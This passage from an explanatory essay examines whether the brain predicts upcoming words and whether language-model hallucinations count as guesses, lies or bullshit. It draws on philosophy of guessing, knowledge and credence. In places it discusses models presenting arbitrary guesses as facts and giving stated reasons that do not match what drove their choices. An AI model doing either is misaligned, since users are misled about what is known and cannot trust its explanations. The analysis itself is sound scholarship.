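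Azizpour and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of pre-activation, which goes slightly further than their results allow. Removing everything the earlier and later activity had in common eliminated the overlap just before the word, but it would have eliminated genuine pre-activation as well. The brain might also represent an expected word differently from one it has heard.

Their other main test is more direct evidence against long-range prediction. Earlier research with fMRI, a slower method of recording brain activity, had found that including future words improved predictions of the brain's response. In the faster recordings, including the next word helped only after the person had heard it, whereas including the previous word still helped after that word had ended.

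Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, suggest that the early signal can arise because neighbouring words share information, so activity related to one word can appear to anticipate the next. Azizpour and colleagues report that the study found similar early patterns when its method was used to predict the sound of the speech instead of brain activity. A sound recording can't anticipate anything, so these patterns alone aren't evidence of prediction. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, also warns that the structure of language could produce the apparent effect. The two critical studies share an author and a research institute, so they are not fully independent.

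Similarities between brains and language models don't settle the question either. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) examined how well the order of a model's layers matches the timing of brain responses. If shared next-word prediction caused the match, the match should be weaker for surprising words. The study found no significant difference in the match between the most expected quarter of the words and the most surprising quarter (p = 0.61). This result doesn't support the prediction account, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

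Other researchers use language models' word probabilities to calculate surprisal, the same measure of surprise that Friston uses, and compare it with human reading effort. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) questions what a correlation between the two explains, because the probabilities of likely next words varied greatly between layers and the three models arrived at their predictions in very different ways. The correlation may show that models and readers depend on the same patterns in language without showing that they use those patterns in the same way.

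People can predict words when asked, and predictability affects how they read. But the evidence doesn't show that listeners routinely represent the next word in advance, let alone that they compute a probability for every possible word, as a language model does.

### Objections to predictive processing

Critics of the general theory ask why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't sit in a dark, silent room, where its input would be perfectly predictable. Defenders reply that surprise depends on the kind of animal. A hungry animal's brain predicts that it will be fed and warm, so staying in a dark room without food would soon produce large prediction errors and lead it to move.

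This reply answers the objection by treating needs as predictions. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a theorist could explain almost any behaviour afterwards by choosing suitable expectations and precisions. Specific models can avoid this problem. The 1999 simulation learned only from natural images, not from recordings of neurons, yet its responses to lines of different lengths closely resembled those of neurons in cats. Results like this support a particular model of vision much more than they support a theory of the whole mind.

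Evidence about the brain's wiring is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Theorists have shown that the same calculations would work if predictions travelled up the hierarchy and errors down. A finding that conflicts with the standard circuit may therefore rule out that circuit without ruling out predictive processing.

In active inference, the brain moves an arm by predicting the sensations of the movement, so imagining the movement should also cause it. Clark addresses this difficulty by adopting a proposal from Friston and colleagues that the brain turns down the precision of errors about the body's position. The brain can then use the rest of its model to work out the likely consequences while the arm stays still. The same mechanism could help people understand someone else's movements. The proposal is coherent, but it adds to the list of things precision is used to explain, and each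 explanation needs its own evidence.

Attention may be harder to explain. If attention goes wherever the brain expects large and reliable prediction errors, this could explain how someone concentrates on one part of a scene. Critics object that the idea can't explain how someone looks for a red cup, since a cup that matches the expectation should produce a small error and attract less attention.

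*What active inference still can't do* disputes a claim that active inference explains how people pick out what is relevant and ignore the rest. The parked-car calculation shows the difficulty because it assumes that the observation is about the car and has a known variance. A brain receives an enormous number of signals and would have to work out which ones bear on the car before it could use the formula.

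Clark acknowledges that his original article neglected how prediction relates to the many other processes behind intelligent behaviour. He describes people as prediction machines that also rely on simpler biological strategies. This more modest theory is easier to defend, but it gives less support to Alexander's claim that people are predictors in the way language models are.

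## Whether a next-token prediction is a guess

Scott Alexander also compares language models with students taking exams. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), he objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes false answers look like madness or some inhuman defect. He thinks models give false answers for the same reason he used to guess C on multiple-choice tests.

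### The exam analogy

Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but never on questions that needed a written answer, although the same logic applied. He estimates that Thomas Edison is the right answer to 10% of "who invented" questions in American history, and that one American in 10,000 is called John Smith. Writing either name would not have lost him any points and might occasionally have earned one. Even a made-up essay on the cotton gin might have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but most students don't write one because they would look foolish. Alexander argues that models have no such shame, and that training rewards a right guess while a wrong one "isn't punished". He therefore treats guessing as the default and attributes abstention to post-training.

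His claim about punishment is right for some kinds of training and wrong for others. When reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, as in his exams. But pretraining penalizes confident errors heavily. The network also gives every possible token a probability, so it never has to choose between answering and leaving a blank. The software's sampling then turns those probabilities into a single invented date.

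Alexander also concludes that models are "still guessing" after training because the training consisted of guessing. This conflicts with his other essay, where he argues that the process that shaped a system doesn't determine what the system does. If a network can learn to add by predicting tokens, the sums it does afterwards need not be guesses.

He originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. A model that writes "John Smith" has no better answer to hide, so he says the name is its real best guess and that the model knows it is probably wrong. His evidence that the model knows this is the weakly supported finding about deception features. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a network can detect what it doesn't know. But when that model credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written, its signal apparently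 indicated that it knew the answer, so it is hard to say that it knew it was probably wrong.

### Confabulation, bullshit and bare probabilities

Some people prefer the word "confabulation". In neurology, a patient who confabulates fills a gap in memory with a false account and believes it, whereas someone who guesses is aware of the gap. The Karpathy answer is therefore closer to a confabulation than to a guess. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the word for wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, whether or not the network has an internal signal that it lacks the fact.

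A model's false answers aren't necessarily guesses just because its internal activity differs between true and false answers. Some brain-imaging studies have found that true and false memories produced different activity even when people endorsed both equally. Likewise, a probe may separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones even though the model doesn't use the difference.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" in favour of "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a passage quoted by Language Log, Frankfurt writes that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may not care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues argue that models can't care about truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that only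 appears to aim at it. They define one kind of bullshit by this indifference alone and another that also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. According to a summary on LLRX, a legal research site, they argue that models clearly meet at least one of these definitions.

A base model that continues "Her birthday is" with a random date can fairly be called indifferent to truth, since nothing in the process depends on when she was born. The description fits less well for an assistant whose answers change with an internal signal of whether it can recall the fact. Developers can also reward truth directly, as *TruthRL* did. A person's concern for truth may involve more, such as minding being wrong, but an assistant that withholds answers it can't support isn't simply indifferent.

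The word "bullshit" is also too broad for some purposes. Hicks and colleagues apply it to everything a model writes, true or false, so the correct answer "Paris" is as much bullshit as an invented birthday. Users who want to know which answers to trust need a word that distinguishes between the two.

A different objection is that a model only computes probabilities, so the words "guess", "lie" and "bullshit" don't apply to it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who says that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. The objection has some force, since a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain hasn't guessed that it will stay dry. But the software then picks tokens until it has written an answer, such as "3 March" for someone's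 birthday, which is either right or wrong. That answer could still be a guess even if the probabilities behind it are not.

### What philosophers mean by a guess

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2022) uses the example of guessing where Latif, a student accepted by four law schools, will go. Of the applicants with the same four offers, 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard", but "not Yale" sounds odd even though it is more probable than "Yale".

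They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "One of the four" is certain to be right but tells the listener nothing, while "Yale" is informative but probably wrong. A formula of the kind they propose gives each guess the value

value = probability of being right × J^(share of the options ruled out)

J is how much the guesser cares about being informative. At J = 1, only accuracy counts. The highest value in each column is in bold.

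| Guess | Probability | Options ruled out | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 4 | J = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3 of 4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.07 | **3.04** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 2 of 4 | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.36** | 2.72 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1 of 4 | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| One of the four | 100% | none | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Not Yale | 62% | 1 of 4 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.24 |

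The best guess depends on J, but it is never "not Yale". "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out one school and is more likely to be right, so it is better at every J. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts that good guesses balance accuracy and specificity, but argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's way of combining them breaks some plausible rules, and develops a different way.

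An exam that gives marks only for an exact answer removes this choice. If a question asks for a date, "some time in spring" gets no marks, so a student who doesn't know has to name a day or leave a blank. A chatbot that names a date when asked for a stranger's birthday is answering as if it were taking such an exam. Outside an exam, a single date is a very poor guess. By the formula above, with 365 equally likely dates, naming one date is better than naming two only if J is greater than 2³⁶⁵, a number with 110 digits.

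The student in the exam knows he is guessing, but philosophers also use "guess" in a broader sense that covers much of what people believe. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, argues that to think something is to guess it, and that this can be rational at any level of confidence. Suppose that horse A has a 40% chance of winning a race and horses B and C have 30% each. It is natural to say "I think A will win", though A will probably lose. What a person thinks also depends on the question. If asked whether A will win or lose, the same person should say it will lose.

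*Thinking and being sure* (Goodman and Holguín, 2022) distinguishes thinking that something is true from being sure of it. People are usually sure of their own names, but may only think that it will rain this month. So calling an answer a guess in Holguín's sense does not criticize it. People who criticize a speaker for "just guessing" mean that the speaker has no good basis for the answer, or sounds sure without one.

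Holguín also argues that a person's degrees of confidence don't always settle what the person thinks, and that in many cases the person literally chooses what to think. Someone who finds two horses equally likely to win could pick either. When a model has no information about a birthday, many more options are tied, and the software picks one at random. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts. Each date might count as a guess, but it would be odd to say that the model thought any of them was his birthday.

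The philosopher Sophie Horowitz connects guesses to credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim. A walker who is 75% confident that the path home is on the left should guess "left" if she has to choose. Horowitz proposes that credences are accurate to the extent that they license true guesses. The credence is separate from the guess, since the walker has it before anyone asks her to choose. A network's probabilities are at most like the credence. Ordinary sampling from the same probabilities doesn't follow the rule for guessing well, because it would produce "right" a quarter of the time, while the walker should guess "left" every time.

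### When a right answer is knowledge

People often contrast guessing with knowing. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), by the philosopher Edmund Gettier, argues against the traditional definition of knowledge, on which a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. A. J. Ayer's version, which Gettier cites, also requires her to be sure. The usual objection is that a justified belief can be true by luck. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time.

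In later accounts, whether a person knows something depends on how they came to be right. Reliabilists require that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and others require that the person not be right by accident. A language model could meet the reliability requirement, and testers can check whether it does by rewording the question, adding misleading suggestions to the prompt and asking about similar facts.

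Justification is harder to apply. If it requires only good evidence, the many texts that name Paris as the capital of France may be enough. If it requires being able to give one's reasons, the reasons a model gives must be the ones that produced its answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether this holds for simple choices. They had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two options described by four attributes. Drugs, for example, were described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. They then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much weight each attribute had.

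The fitted model predicted 80% of new choices, so the choices weren't arbitrary. But the attribute that a language model named as most important matched the fitted model's top attribute only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from the fitted model, which only approximates how the language model chooses. Even so, a plausible reason written next to an answer is limited evidence that the language model chose the answer for that reason.

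Being sure may not be necessary for knowledge. In *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel discuss Colin Radford's 1966 example of Jean, a student who is certain that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, Jean feels that he is guessing but gets many right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Radford thinks Jean knows the date without believing it. The standard reply is that this isn't a clear case of knowledge. The debate of the late 1960s and early 1970s ended in stalemate, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel have revived it with five cases, one adapted from Radford's, and evidence that other people share their intuitions.

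One correct date could be luck, but many show that Jean has learned some history and that his feeling of guessing is wrong. Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge in terms of skill, allows for an intermediate case in which a person is just reliable enough at a task but does not know where her reliability ends. Her correct guesses show what he calls animal knowledge, but not reflective knowledge, which also requires awareness of one's limits.

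A model like Jean would withhold answers it could have got right, which researchers can test for by making it answer anyway. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, few of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been justified. The Qwen model trained with R-Tuning looks more like Jean, because it solved most grade-school word problems before the training and declined most of them afterward, though the training may also have damaged its ability to solve them.

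### The training task, the distribution and the answer

"Guess" can describe the task that trains a network, the distribution it computes for one token, or the answer a user reads. Calling the training task guessing is a convenient metaphor from Shannon's game, but unlike Shannon's player, the network doesn't name anything. A distribution over one token isn't a guess either, because it doesn't settle on an option. Similarly, the subpersonal predictions of the visual system aren't guesses by the person who sees. Only the answer can be a guess in the ordinary sense, and whether it is one depends on what the answer is based on.

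Alexander points out that neither a person nor a model can do much better than "Smith" after "I went out with my friend Mr." "Smith" is a guess, and probably a wrong one, if the aim is to recover the missing word of an existing text. But if a user has asked for a short story, the same word from the same distribution is an invention, and it can't be wrong because there is no fact for it to match. The probabilities alone therefore can't show whether a piece of text is a guess.

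When asked for the capital of France, a good model answers "Paris" in almost every sample, however the question is worded. On a reliabilist account, this is a strong candidate for knowledge, if models can have beliefs at all. The random choice of tokens doesn't make the answer a guess, because it mostly affects phrasing, such as whether the model says "Paris" or "It's Paris". If sampling occasionally produced "Lyon", that would be more like a slip of the tongue than a bad guess.

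If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and its training text never gave the date or any hint of it, whatever date it writes is an arbitrary pick. It will be right one time in 365, but only by luck, which isn't knowledge on any of these accounts. The word "guess" describes where the date came from, but not how the model presents it. A person who guesses openly says something like "no idea, maybe 3 March", while a model that writes "She was born on 3 March" presents the guess as a fact. Alexander's "shameless" partly captures this, but a model could feel no shame and still serve the reader well by saying that it was guessing.

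Asked for 47 × 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the total is 1,692. The software samples each token, but the answer is still a calculation, because it comes from a method that gives the right result when each step is right. A calculation can contain errors, and if each of ten steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are is only about 90%. A model that writes "1,692" at once might have calculated it internally, remembered it or picked a plausible number, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. Written steps are also weaker evidence of calculation if the model had already settled on the answer and produced them to fit.

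The France and birthday answers can look the same, and the software produces both by sampling. They differ in whether the network has learned the fact. "It only predicts the next token" is true of both, so it can't explain why only one is reliable.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

On Horowitz's account, a guess expresses someone's degrees of confidence. If models have none, they can guess only in a figurative sense. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who credit models with confidence usually mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

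Keeling and Street's main argument for credences is that they might best explain what models can do. A model that navigates a simulated space from text commands might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street accept that probes can read information about truth from activations, but object that this information might belong to some other kind of state. For example, a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

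Measuring a model's beliefs by its token probabilities is a separate problem, because those probabilities depend on the temperature, a setting that divides the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they have about 84% and 16% at 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at 2. But a user can't change what a model believes by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. That removes the distortion but doesn't by itself show that how often a model gives an answer reflects its beliefs.

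A credence is also about a claim, while the network's probabilities are about tokens. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its first token is "Yes" with a probability of 50%, "Sure" with 15%, "No" with 15%, "Probably" with 12% and something irrelevant with 8%. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
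|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 50% |
| All affirmative tokens | 0.50 + 0.15 | 65% |
| Affirmative tokens as a share of affirmative and negative ones | 0.65 ÷ 0.80 | 81% |

They reject all three. The last does best, but it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to add a 12% chance of saying "probably" to a 50% chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question can also change the numbers.

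These are good reasons not to equate any one number with a belief, but the numbers can still be evidence, just as a noisy thermometer still carries information about the temperature. Keeling and Street's complaint that nobody had shown how a model's confidence reaches its answers is also weaker now, because Kumaran and colleagues have traced Gemma 3's stated confidence partly to an assessment the network stored when it finished answering.

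Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network instead. They propose four tests for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can pass to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
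- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output, so altering it changes the output in the expected way.

Herrmann and Levinstein show why one test isn't enough. An earlier team had trained probes that could tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but its datasets contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Other researchers found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. They leave open whether any current model passes all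 four tests.

Sceptics doubt that the search makes sense. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it a mistake to argue in this way from a system's goal to how the system achieves it. Like Alexander, they point to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but still left them able to track the truth in many areas. A network could also learn to track the truth if this helped it predict text.

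That reply shows only that models could have beliefs about the world. The sceptics' position is strongest where what people write differs from what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves note that a probe for truth might instead detect whether a statement is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it. A network that tracks what people write will confidently give the wrong answer when asked about a common misconception. But people who learn a misconception from books also repeat it confidently, and they have a false belief about the world rather than a true one about books. So such an error doesn't settle whether the model's state is about the world or about what people write.

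In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether treating a model as having a belief helps to predict what it does, leaving the internal question aside. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or whether to accept a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from its answers to some of the prompts and used that number to predict its other answers.

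For the most capable models, one number was enough to predict their answers well. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. A second number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models' answers were much less coherent. Capable models' stated probabilities were also relatively good measures of the inferred belief. This is notable because Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Freedman and Toni had found earlier that the credences models report don't satisfy basic axioms of probability, but the two findings are compatible because Smolin and Wilder allow each answer to reflect the underlying belief imperfectly, as people's answers do.

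The result is evidence that the model has beliefs in the sense of patterns that make its behaviour predictable. Some philosophers hold that belief is nothing more than this. Horowitz (2024), in *Do credences model guesses?*, explores the related idea that credences represent a person's dispositions to guess. But Keeling and Street think researchers use "belief" to mean a mental state that causes behaviour, and coherent answers alone don't show that a model has one. A model's answers could also be coherent but wrong about a patient.

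The experiments also gave the model evidence to weigh, such as a patient's age and test results. A question about a stranger's birthday provides no such evidence, and the relevant number is the model's confidence that it can recall the date. Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether one inferred number would also predict when a model says "I don't know".
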